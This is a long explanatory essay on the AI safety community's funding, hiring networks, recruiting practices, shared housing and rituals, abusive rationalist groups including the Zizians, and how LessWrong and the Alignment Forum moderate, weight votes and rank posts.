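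Someone without a fellowship, or at the end of one, can ask a grantmaker to fund independent work. A reader of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* quoted the fund's rule of thumb of offering new and unproven grantees roughly 70% of what they would earn in industry, and asked why it didn't match academic pay instead. The reply was that professors also get prestige, tenure and "the ability to tyrannize your grad students", none of which the fund can provide. Because such grants pay less than industry and offer no security, they probably appeal most to people who already care about the work.

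A job at an AI company pays far more than doctoral study. The average stipend for a computer science doctorate is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer, and Ahmed mentions $400,000 as a possible salary for alignment work at Anthropic. Most of the people she has interviewed struck her as very earnest, so greed is a poor explanation of why they came, though such high pay could still make it hard to leave.

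### Hiring people one already knows

Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he knows. Anybody else is "literally a random person from the internet", whom he has to check from scratch. The time saved matters to people who think that superintelligence may arrive within a decade, and for years the field had few candidates anyway. Employers also learn things from a colleague's recommendation that a CV leaves out, such as whether the candidate admits mistakes. But people who hire this way never find out whom they missed, such as a good statistician who has never been to Berkeley or London.

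The links are easy to trace at METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, a large funder, and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When Transformer wrote about him, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handle such ties in good faith. But people at funders, testers, regulators and AI companies can all have friends at the organisations they deal with, and outsiders cannot check how they handle those ties.

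Academics also marry one another, and most small fields rely partly on personal connections. The problem may be worse here because the same circle influences both hiring and grants, so a few people's taste in research can spread widely. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suspects that this happened with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's inner mechanisms piece by piece. He called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed it to the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a drier explanation of its appeal to academics in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in this area, so enthusiasm for a research topic can fade even in a close-knit field.

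### Who pays, and for how many

In September 2025, a forum user estimated that about 1,100 people worked in the field full-time or the equivalent, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The count is rough. The user found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, as well as the AI Now Institute, which is better known for its work on present harms. The true figure could easily be a few hundred higher or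 lower, but the field has almost certainly grown quickly.

This growth has probably continued. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes a move to three cohorts a year. If each has about 120 fellows, MATS alone would train about 360 people a year, more than half the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count.

AI companies pay their own safety staff. Outside the companies, American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most non-profits rely on private donors, many of them with strong ties to effective altruism. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that the organization has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". That is about $100 million a year, or roughly $90,000 for each of the 1,100 people in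 the forum user's count, many of whom work for companies or governments and don't need it. This estimate is crude, since some of the money goes to people outside the count. Still, if Coefficient Giving changed its mind about this funding, many jobs would be at risk.

*Math for AI safety* lists other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute, so a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can apply elsewhere. But a small circle of donors aligned with effective altruism also pays for much of the training, including MATS and the similar programme ARENA. A recruit's fellowship, first grant and employer may all depend on the same few donors.

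How these grantmakers choose projects is contentious. An advocate who had run a policy group on such grants looked up the staff of five large funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. The advocate also complained that the funders judge most applications for AI governance work without written criteria. The advocate had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the flats it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Everybody could see the scores. The advocate admits that AI safety has nothing so easy to count, since the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a scoring sheet might end up rewarding citations and meetings. But applicants would at least know what the funder wanted, and outsiders could criticise the criteria.

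The advocate had a stake in the matter, having argued more broadly for moving money from research to political advocacy. By the advocate's estimate, American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and the grantmaking teams had four academic types for every political one. Grantmakers may well be funding work that resembles their own. Other funders also favour technical research. *Studying People to Study AI* notes the same focus on alignment in grant programmes run by OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, and argues that funders should allow for the higher cost of research with human participants.

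Funding also supports careers in policy. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society says that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He worries that this crowds out other views of AI.

Some people accept the field's funding without sharing its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who used grants from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic fund, to get out of a term's teaching, and who thought of the money as just a grant from somewhere. An EA Forum user remembers people faking an effective altruist identity while that money was available, then going quiet when FTX collapsed. So the field has convinced fewer people than its growth suggests, though nobody knows how many fewer.

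### Four practices that keep the community going

Ahmed had been running into members of this community since she was a graduate student at Berkeley, and thought of them as tight-knit but outside the mainstream. When the Future Fund appeared in 2022, she expected its money to change that. She told Hendrix that she had asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. They decided that it would at least show how waves of AI hype work and how people build careers around beliefs that few have criticised. The community kept growing after the fund collapsed.

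The researchers asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain the community. They started with the Future Fund and looked early on at 80,000 Hours, then chose the four practices they analysed. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together, announced a companion project on what people working on alignment do in their jobs.

Forums and career advice bring people in and give them something to do. Forecasts give them dates and probabilities to plan around. A student who expects human-level AI in five years, for example, has a reason to skip a doctorate. Members often post research papers without waiting for peer review, which lets them build on one another's work quickly. Prize competitions pay people, whether or not they are members, to work on questions a funder has chosen.

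The Future Fund offered the largest prizes. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. After the bankruptcy, Beckstead added that the prizes would very probably never be paid and pointed contestants to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. Other competitions from the same period offered $20,000 for arguments about AI safety and $100,000 for imagined future worlds. Offering a prize for testing a funder's assumptions is some evidence against the view that the community is closed, although the funder still sets the question.

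Members also disagree about the value of these practices. On the EA Forum, one member defended forecasting as a way to weed out inaccurate models of the world. Another described a bad habit in the community of putting made-up numbers into a simple model, getting a scary result and calling it a forecast.

Ahmed's most serious charge is about openness. After a talk at Princeton, someone asked her whether the community discloses its funding, as researchers with tobacco money have to. She told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had instead seen forum posts suggesting that people not mention, or play down, a project's link to effective altruism. That would be a real problem if it were common, but she did not say how common it is.

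The study's search started from an effective altruist's fund and an effective altruist careers site, so it was bound to find effective altruists and may have missed safety researchers who came through ordinary computer science. By design, the study also does not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in any depth. Other academic fields have mailing lists, prizes and senior people who find jobs for junior ones, so without a comparison it is hard to tell which of these practices are specific to AI safety.

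The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday. Its co-editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf, the other editor, defended the arrangement, saying that earlier reviewers had discouraged the authors from writing about power and had found their papers too negative about the computing community. He may be right about those reviewers, but a paper about an insular community would persuade more people if some of its critics had reviewed it.

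Members could have made these points. When somebody linked to the paper on LessWrong, the link drew three comments, all about how hard the opening was to read.

### Convinced before the counterarguments

Members have been more forthcoming about a related worry, that recruits accept the conclusion before they hear the case against it. A post on the EA Forum, first drafted in December 2022, describes how this happens. Many of the people who run student groups and workshops believe that AI safety matters but are not experts in it or in machine learning. They want members to do useful work later, so they have little reason to dwell on the argument's weak points. They may mention that some researchers see a risk of catastrophe but leave out how widely researchers differ. Members skim the reading, notice their confusion and go home believing the conclusion anyway. Anyone with doubts can tell which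 answer the group favors, and may keep quiet.

The post cites a remark by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that few people can give an argument for working on existential risk from AI that he doesn't consider obviously flawed. JWS made a similar complaint in *JWS's Quick takes* after a 2024 effective altruism conference in London, writing that the case for AI's overwhelming importance "has been under-argued for and under-scrutinised".

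Recruits who become recruiters make this worse. *Now what?* describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer reasons that she would double her impact by bringing in two people like herself. It points out that if everyone reasoned that way, nobody would be left to do the actual work. Someone who goes straight from joining to recruiting also never has to test the argument on a research problem, which might expose its weak points.

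The forum post proposes some simple remedies. Groups could do the reading during the meeting, so that everyone has read it. The organiser could ask a member to summarise the argument, then see whether people can make a strong case for and against it. The post also recommends that organisers invite disagreement while still challenging bad ideas, and that they keep up with what other machine learning researchers think. It suggests they stop treating conversations as attempts to persuade and focus on helping already motivated people apply for opportunities. The post doesn't report how well any of this worked. A researcher could find out fairly easily by asking members of different groups to state the best objection to the case for AI risk.

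These remedies are for reading groups, where a member who changes her mind loses little more than an evening's company. The post includes none for fellows, who have more at stake because they receive a mentor, a stipend and free housing.

Its author also conceded that careful reasoning might be overrated, because people may be able to do useful work on AI safety without their own view of why it matters, and some who try to think it through might end up confused and do nothing.

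## Shared homes, rituals and groups that turned abusive

MATS fellows get free housing for about twelve weeks, and those who stay in the field may go on living with people who work in it. Transformer reports that researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles sometimes live with, date and talk online with only each other. Much of the field is in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders and researchers share a handful of buildings. Nearly all safety researchers in the Bay Area have a close friend or romantic partner at an AI company or in their own office. These ties create conflicts of interest in grantmaking, but they also give newcomers to an expensive city somewhere to live and people to eat with.

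### Housemates and colleagues

In the August 2025 Asterisk investigation *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan identifies Benton House as the first rationalist group house. It was meant to recruit talented young rationalists. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. At Benton House he got out of bed because he believed that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now thinks that people burn out if they live like that for too long. But he did learn, and he now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. People from similar groups remembered learning to drive, once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok, and helping somebody immigrate.

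Some group houses in Berkeley have included children, and the other adults helped look after them. Shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, have housed staff from several organisations. The community's best-known venue is Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that is now a conference centre where visitors can also stay. The non-profit that runs it, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs LessWrong, the community's main forum.

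Somebody who lives this way can lose several things at once. A researcher who decides that her employer's project is useless may keep quiet because saying so could upset a housemate who works on it and a partner who depends on the same funder. If she resigns, she may have to look for a new home too. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people can have very good and very bad experiences in the same organisation. In her view, much depends on whether a person feels safe enough to object or walk away.

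Shared houses also fail in more ordinary ways. In Manchester, the founder of one rationalist house complained that housemates had left without warning, owing about £3,000 in rent and bills. The housemates disputed the amount.

Housemates can hold different religious beliefs. Heninger (2024), a Christian, describes in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* living in a rationalist group house, working at an AI safety office and going to church every week. About five people said they would like his opinion of the community's midwinter ceremony, so he went to the one in Berkeley in December 2023. Disagreeing about religion is probably less risky than disagreeing about AI, because nobody's salary depends on religion.

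### The Secular Solstice

Raymond Arnold, a humanist and former Catholic, held the first Secular Solstice in a New York apartment in December 2011. According to the organisers' account on the Secular Solstice website, 20 friends lit oil lamps, plasma balls and imitation lightsabers, then slowly put them out until one candle remained. They put that out too, sat in darkness, then relit everything while singing about a brighter tomorrow. Arnold had hoped that atheists in general would adopt the holiday. It has spread to several countries but remains largely a rationalist tradition.

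In *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*, Royster describes the gathering in Berkeley on 6 December 2025, when nearly 500 people came to a music venue near the university. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A live band and a choir of 28 led the singing, which began with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". The chandeliers then dimmed a little with each sombre song or speech. One speaker talked about cryogenically preserving a friend who had died. Then Arnold sat on the edge of the stage in the dark and whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought this could be the last Solstice.

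The next songs were more defiant, and the lights slowly came back up. Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher who makes YouTube videos, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about the threat of nuclear war. In his version, the AI should find people working, singing, playing with their children and calling their elected representatives. Yudkowsky stood up in the audience and said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". The evening ended with a song about people travelling beyond Earth and waving goodbye to a dying sun.

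Most of the audience probably weren't as pessimistic about the future as Arnold. In *Follow Through on Bay Solstice*, which he posted on LessWrong afterwards, he estimated that under a quarter were. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and has helped produce the event since 2015, told Royster that she was "not as doomy as Ray" but found his fear plausible. Amanda Luce had worried that the theme would shut out newcomers. Walking to the afterparty at Lighthaven, she felt the service had been for people like her, "the AI Doomers".

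Arnold wrote that organisers shouldn't exploit a ritual with a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people think. He ran three rehearsals of the ceremony, tried to invite people he expected to dislike the theme, and was still changing a speech half an hour before the start. Some people left halfway through, before the part meant to comfort them. He promised a refund to anyone who went home feeling worse. One person who had stayed away told him that rationalists have a fixation on pessimism and that the ceremony gave people status for being sad in public. Arnold thought this was a real concern.

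He had also wanted a speaker who wasn't working on AI risk, but couldn't find one. A few people considered speaking but decided the mood of the event didn't suit them. So the speakers' views were more alike than he had intended. According to Arnold, the feedback showed that only a small minority had felt alienated or annoyed, but people who walked out are probably less likely to fill in a form. He told Royster that a Solstice about AI pessimism was important to do once but wouldn't be healthy as a habit.

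### How some small groups went wrong

Brennan counts about half a dozen small groups with very odd ideas that have formed among rationalists, and some of them did no harm. Brennan, who is also a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups, including Brennan's exes and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. People probably told Brennan things they wouldn't have told a stranger, but it is hard for an interviewer to be detached about friends.

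Brennan's explanation begins with the hope new members take from Yudkowsky's Sequences, that learning to think better will let them solve all their problems and join the small elite who will shape humanity's future. Brennan says this isn't true, and that people who wanted it to be true often look for somebody who can deliver it. Many of those who ended up in bad groups were mentally ill, traumatised or struggling to pay Bay Area rents. Transgender people were particularly likely to be among them, partly because families often cut them off and a group that accepts them can feel like a refuge. Blume was also vulnerable and believed in the cause as sincerely as anyone, but people at Benton House helped him turn that belief into a job.

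Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, is an example of a group that went wrong without a malicious leader. Everything known about its troubles comes from people's recollections rather than court findings. Its researchers developed "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolves to tell the truth and then says what she really believes. Someone who was briefly irritated with her partner might report that she didn't love him, and then leave him. When the theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers tried bodywork, and some came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time many came to believe that the occult was real, and by the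 end factions were fighting each other with rituals.

The former Leverage staff Brennan interviewed said that no single person was to blame. A trainer who broke somebody down in a six-hour session might have panic attacks after her own session that kept her from sleeping. Researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and Leverage provided their meals and transport and handled their post. Some found themselves helpless after they left. Research groups kept their work secret from one another, so groups that were doing well couldn't warn those in trouble. Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse, because Leverage staff had to defend their employer at parties and so went to fewer of them.

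Conditions varied a lot inside Leverage. Groups with a practical goal, such as one building a cryptocurrency, tended to be healthier than those that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Brennan sees the same contrast with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on better thinking. It mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and never got as bad as Leverage. Practical work may keep people in touch with reality, since they can see whether a program runs. But steadier people may also have chosen the practical groups, and people who are already fighting tend to have longer conversations about their feelings. Ten interviews are too few to tell these explanations apart.

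A leader can also make it look as if others in the group agree with him when most don't. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader was accused of rape. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others. If a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others to talk to the objector. If three of them said he was wrong and the fourth took his side, he sent only the fourth. This works well even when most people think the leader is wrong. If each follower has a 30% chance of agreeing with him, the chance that at least one of four will agree is 76%.

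Brennan's interviewees also blamed the stakes. If humanity may soon die out, a job as a nurse or a novelist can seem pointless, yet many people don't have the skills for AI research or policy. Some latch onto any project that seems like it might help, or spend years trying to fix whatever they think stops them from being useful. Brennan thinks the early writing made this worse by celebrating lone heroes, when the real work is mostly paperwork and small changes to code. The first script for Arnold's Solstice had a similar gap. About three months before the event, he asked Anthropic's model Claude what the script was missing, and Claude's answer was a song about the unglamorous daily work of trying.

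Fear of AI gave people in these groups a reason to hurry, but it wasn't the main thing they talked about. Leverage's theories were about psychology, and Black Lotus borrowed much of its language from a role-playing game. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". To test that, someone would have to count abusive groups among other organizations in the same cities, such as yoga studios or start-ups.

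### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists who came out of the rationalist community. Investigators have linked them to six deaths. They are named after Ziz LaSota, whom the authorities describe as their leader. LaSota moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists, but fell out with their organisations. The Center for Applied Rationality stopped inviting her to its events, and in 2019 police arrested her and three others for protesting at one of those events. The group had been estranged from the wider community for years before the first violent death.

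None of the killings had led to a conviction by the autumn of 2026. Prosecutors claim that in November 2022 three tenants facing eviction attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California. The attackers impaled Lind with a sword, and he shot one tenant dead and wounded another. The two surviving tenants are due to stand trial in January 2027. At the end of 2022 Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the couple's daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026. She denies it, and has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

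In January 2025 somebody killed Lind, who was due to testify against his former tenants. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder of killing Lind to silence him, and Hopkins reported that Snyder pleaded not guilty. Three days after Lind's death, a border agent, David Maland, and a passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont. The driver, Teresa Youngblut, has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, reports that Youngblut's lawyers question the accuracy of the police accounts of the shooting. The hearing that followed in September was the first in more than a year, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.

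LaSota is charged in federal court with possessing guns while a fugitive. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, reports that she will represent herself. Her lawyers have said that she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Courthouse News noted in 2025 that LaSota had not been charged in any of the killings, but in the same sentence referred to killings "her followers have carried out", although no court had decided that they had.

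Brennan is more confident about the Zizians' motive than the evidence allows. Brennan writes that they used violence because they believed in an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In this version, a person should always escalate when threatened, even when giving in would harm her less, because nobody gains by threatening someone who is certain to fight back. The policy's obvious weakness is that it deters only people who know about it, and most landlords and police officers don't. LaSota's circle did argue for such ideas for years before anybody died. But Brennan also says that the group has no former members to interview and that any account of its inner workings is speculative. A trial may show whether any defendant acted on the theory.

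News reports on these cases name about ten people, or roughly one for every 600 who answered the 2025 Astral Codex Ten survey. Leverage was larger, with a few dozen members at its height. If Brennan's half-dozen groups had 200 members in total, which is a guess, that would be about 3% of the number who took the survey. It would also be 40% of the 500 people at the Berkeley Solstice, though the members belonged to their groups at different times over more than a decade. The best comparison would be with everyone who moved into this social world during those years, but there is no count of them.

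### The comparison with religion

Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of people worried about AI's existential risks as they would be of somebody trying to convert them. Some members don't mind the comparison to religion. Arnold, who now helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, has called himself a "village priest".

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared in detail the popular books of roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found the same pattern, in which the present world is corrupt or limited, a break in history is coming, and afterwards people will live in perfected bodies in a new world. In the modern version, human minds move into machines and escape death. The writers Geraci studied mostly looked forward to this. The anthropologist Beth Singler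 did fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence, and in a 2019 article she described existential despair as well as hope.

The Berkeley Solstice fits the pattern quite well, with its descent into darkness and its closing song about life among the stars. But the ancient writers Geraci discusses believed that God had already settled how history would end, while people at the Solstice think the outcome may depend on what they do. In the comments under *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a reader told Heninger that a Solstice that preached humility and acceptance instead of striving would defeat one of its core purposes. Arnold could also tell the audience that they were probably going to die while expecting most of them to disagree, and few churches would allow such disagreement on a central point of doctrine.

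Members reply that none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, since people who fear it will gather, sing and quote the writers who warned them whether or not they are right. Yudkowsky argued more generally in a 2007 essay, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, that even the strongest idea attracts some foolish supporters, so an honest critic has to answer its best advocates. That seems right, but the resemblance still matters to an outsider who is impressed by how many members agree. If people came to a belief partly through friendship and ritual, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if they had worked it out separately.

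Critics who expect believers to keep believing when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen can point to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The book reported that when nothing happened, committed members who were together believed more strongly and began looking for converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Members had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy, and persuading others would make it easier to keep thinking they had been right.

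In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using newly unsealed archival papers. Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The papers also showed that the researchers had faked psychic messages and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority, so they had helped produce the behaviour they were studying. Dissonance theory has other evidence behind it, mostly from laboratories. But the believers in the most famous supposed case of doubling down seem to have given up instead, so critics can't use it to predict what people worried about AI will do.

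Most predictions about AI are also harder to refute than a prediction of a flood on a particular day. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years, equally likely in each year, and none after that. If five years pass safely and she learns nothing else, her estimate should fall to 33%. But if AI has become much more capable in the meantime, she could reasonably be more worried than before. Arnold said only that the 2025 Solstice could be the last, so another one would not prove him wrong.

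## How online forums decide what gets read

The forum LessWrong reaches far more people than the community's shared houses and venues do. Similarweb, a web traffic company, estimated that it had close to 1.7 million visits a month in 2025. Moderators, voters and a ranking formula largely determine which arguments about AI most visitors see. If a statistician who had never used LessWrong wrote a post arguing that an AI takeover is much less likely than its readers think, they would largely determine how many visitors saw it.

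### Getting past the moderators

According to LessWrong's *Rejected Content Section*, moderators review every new user's first submission before it goes live, and they publish the ones they reject along with a reason. One moderator compares a first post to an admissions essay, and also to an article sent to a journal whose editors have many submissions to read. Moderators are more likely to reject fiction that makes a philosophical point.

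In LessWrong's guide for new users, the moderators ask newcomers to make their point clear in the introduction, reason in probabilities and show that they know what people on the site have already written about the subject. Newcomers may question views that are common there, but they should respond to the existing arguments for them. Posts copied from a personal blog often do badly because they aren't written for LessWrong's readers. The guide also warns that standards are "particularly high" for newcomers who want to talk about AI, since so many now arrive for that reason. They can also try an idea in an open thread, where the bar is much lower.

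A journal would also expect a critic to know the literature. On LessWrong, much of that literature is Yudkowsky's Sequences, so she has to learn the community's own way of arguing before she can dispute its views. This is easier for a statistician than for, say, an anthropologist whose evidence comes from interviews. Still, the moderators have a lot to keep out, such as a submission in LessWrong's public log that offered "a new alternative to the wheel".

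### Votes of different sizes

Once her post is up, readers can vote it up or down. Each user has a karma score, which depends on the votes that other people have given their posts and comments, and users with more karma have stronger votes. They can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. These are some of the weights in the site's table, written by jimrandomh and others:

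| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose twenty newcomers with no karma upvote the statistician's post, which gives it 20 points. Three members with 10,000 karma each cast strong downvotes, which together take away 27. The post ends up at −7, although twenty of its twenty-three voters upvoted it. If every vote counted for one point, it would be at +17.

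The result depends a lot on who uses strong votes. If the three members had cast normal downvotes, the post would have 14 points. If the newcomers had each earned 100 karma and voted strongly, it would have 33 even after the three strong downvotes. A user's first 1,000 karma multiplies the strength of her strong vote by six, while the next 499,000 less than triples it. Voting power therefore differs more between newcomers and regulars than between regulars and the users with the most karma.

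A commenter on LessWrong's *Vote Strength* page recalls that vote weights were partly meant to stop surges of new users from overwhelming the site and its culture. This concern is reasonable for a forum that wants long, careful arguments, because people arriving from a news story could otherwise vote up whatever they already agreed with. Transformer, which criticizes the field's insularity, acknowledges that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host quick, detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues.

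The EA Forum uses the same software as LessWrong, and its users have argued for years about how much weight each vote should carry. In the comments on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user was shocked that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders, and thought this obviously encouraged groupthink. Someone replied that LessWrong is meant to be a walled garden with walls low enough to climb. The figure of 16 was too high for the EA Forum, at least at the time, because, as another commenter noted, nobody there had 25,000 karma, so the strongest vote would have been worth 9 on LessWrong's scale.

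*Revisiting the karma system* similarly complains that concentrated karma lets a fairly small group influence which threads are most visible. Another user objected to having about three and a half times the voting weight of a successful academic who was too busy to post much. Karma measures time spent on the forum as well as good judgement, and the experts a forum should most want to hear from may have the least time to post.

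In the replies to a poll called *Vote power should scale with karma*, a user who follows the forum's animal welfare debates said that a couple of heavily weighted downvotes could quickly bury a reasonable comment in those debates. Another participant said that weighting votes by karma helps make moderation sustainable, and that they agreed with most of the downvoting they saw on posts that fell below zero. But when an established user agrees with the scores, that may only show that established users agree with one another.

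One proposal would keep the weights but count at most a third of the votes on either side as strong when the forum decides whether to hide something. The three members' downvotes would then count as 9, 2 and 2, and the statistician's post would stay visible with 7 points. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how posts would have ranked under different rules, though the people who run the forums could make one from their own records.

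LessWrong has also tried to stop people from voting down whatever they disagree with. Readers of a comment can vote separately on whether they want to see more like it and whether they agree with it. The EA Forum copied the feature, and there the agreement vote doesn't affect karma. This helps critics who reply to other people's posts, because readers can mark a comment as wrong but worth reading. It doesn't much help critics who write their own posts, because posts have only one kind of vote. The guide asks people to judge posts in the same spirit, but the vote doesn't show whether they do.

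### The front page

LessWrong lets people write about almost anything, but by default its front page leaves out posts classed as personal blog posts. It ranks the rest with a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a site for programmers, in which a post's score rises with its karma and falls with its age. If the formula simply divided karma by the post's age in hours plus two, a two-hour-old post with 9 karma would score 2.25, and a day-old post with 50 karma would score 1.92. One strong vote from a member with 10,000 karma could therefore put a new post above one that dozens of people had liked the day before.

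The formula favours whatever is new, which bothered the site's developers. They explain in LessWrong's *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* that they changed the default list so that half of it comes from the old formula and half from a recommendation engine that learns from what each user clicks on, reads and votes for. In early tests people clicked on the engine's suggestions 20–30% more often, but mostly because it had found the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. The developers then required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old, and accepted that people would click less often.

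The site's developers had hoped votes would help the engine find better posts. But users voted for clickbait at least as much as for newer posts, which is a problem for a site that relies on votes to measure quality. The developers also boost posts about rationality and about how the world works. They began doing this when AI seemed about to crowd out all other topics. In the comments on the new users' guide, a reader pointed out that most posts are about AI anyway.

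LessWrong has no advertising, so it doesn't earn more when people scroll for longer. The developer of a newer feed on the site admits that donors still like to see activity graphs go up.

Moderators also feature about three posts a week as "curated". According to LessWrong, more than 30,000 people were on the mailing list for these posts in January 2025, and typically over half opened the email. One moderator's decision to curate the statistician's post could bring it more readers than a hundred votes would.

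### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

If her post is technical enough, it could also appear on the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 for established researchers. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong. By its own count, the forum has about 50–100 members, who can post without review and promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. Even someone who does very good alignment work for a living is likely to be offered membership only after several existing members are excited about that work.

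In the early days there were other ways to get invited to the Alignment Forum. An answer to *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* lists writing good comments on LessWrong, attending the right event, or being "someone whose name I recognize" for good work on alignment. Like hiring in the field, these routes favoured people insiders already knew.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a complaint by a doctoral student who had applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing. The student worked on interpretability and had co-written a review of the subject. The review was posted on the forum through the account of a co-author who was a member, and the student couldn't reply to comments on it.

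An administrator apologised and said a bug had caused the trouble with replies, but defended the closed membership. When the team was planning the forum, nearly all the researchers it consulted said they wouldn't take part in an open one, because the quality of open forums is so low. The administrator said that members were more like curators than authors, and that most people with posts on the forum weren't members. The administrator added that academic discussion is mostly closed too, and that outsiders can at least read this forum and comment through LessWrong.

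The student replied that anybody can join an academic discussion by getting a paper accepted, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Alignment Forum. A researcher outside the community would have to post on a site about rationality and hope somebody noticed. The student also warned the forum against looking like an old boys' club.

The administrator was probably right that an open forum would have lost the people it was built for. The student's point about having no way to ask for a decision was also fair. Non-members can now submit work directly to the AI Alignment Forum, which promises them a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the work.

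### Posts that an AI wrote

Moderators now spend much of their effort dealing with text written by language models. In March 2025 LessWrong banned first-time contributors from using any AI-written text. Established users could use it if they vouched for the result and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. The policy also makes an exception for AI agents, which may post without a human collaborator if they have information that is not widely known and a considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

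In March 2026 the moderators on LessWrong admitted that they had enforced their ban on AI-style writing "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Under the new policy, all users must put text that an AI wrote or heavily edited in labelled blocks. If a detection program finds too much of it elsewhere in a post, the site rejects the post automatically, even if the author is well established. The moderators argue that readers want to know what a person believes, and that an author who is asked why she is so confident about a sentence shouldn't have to answer that she didn't write it.

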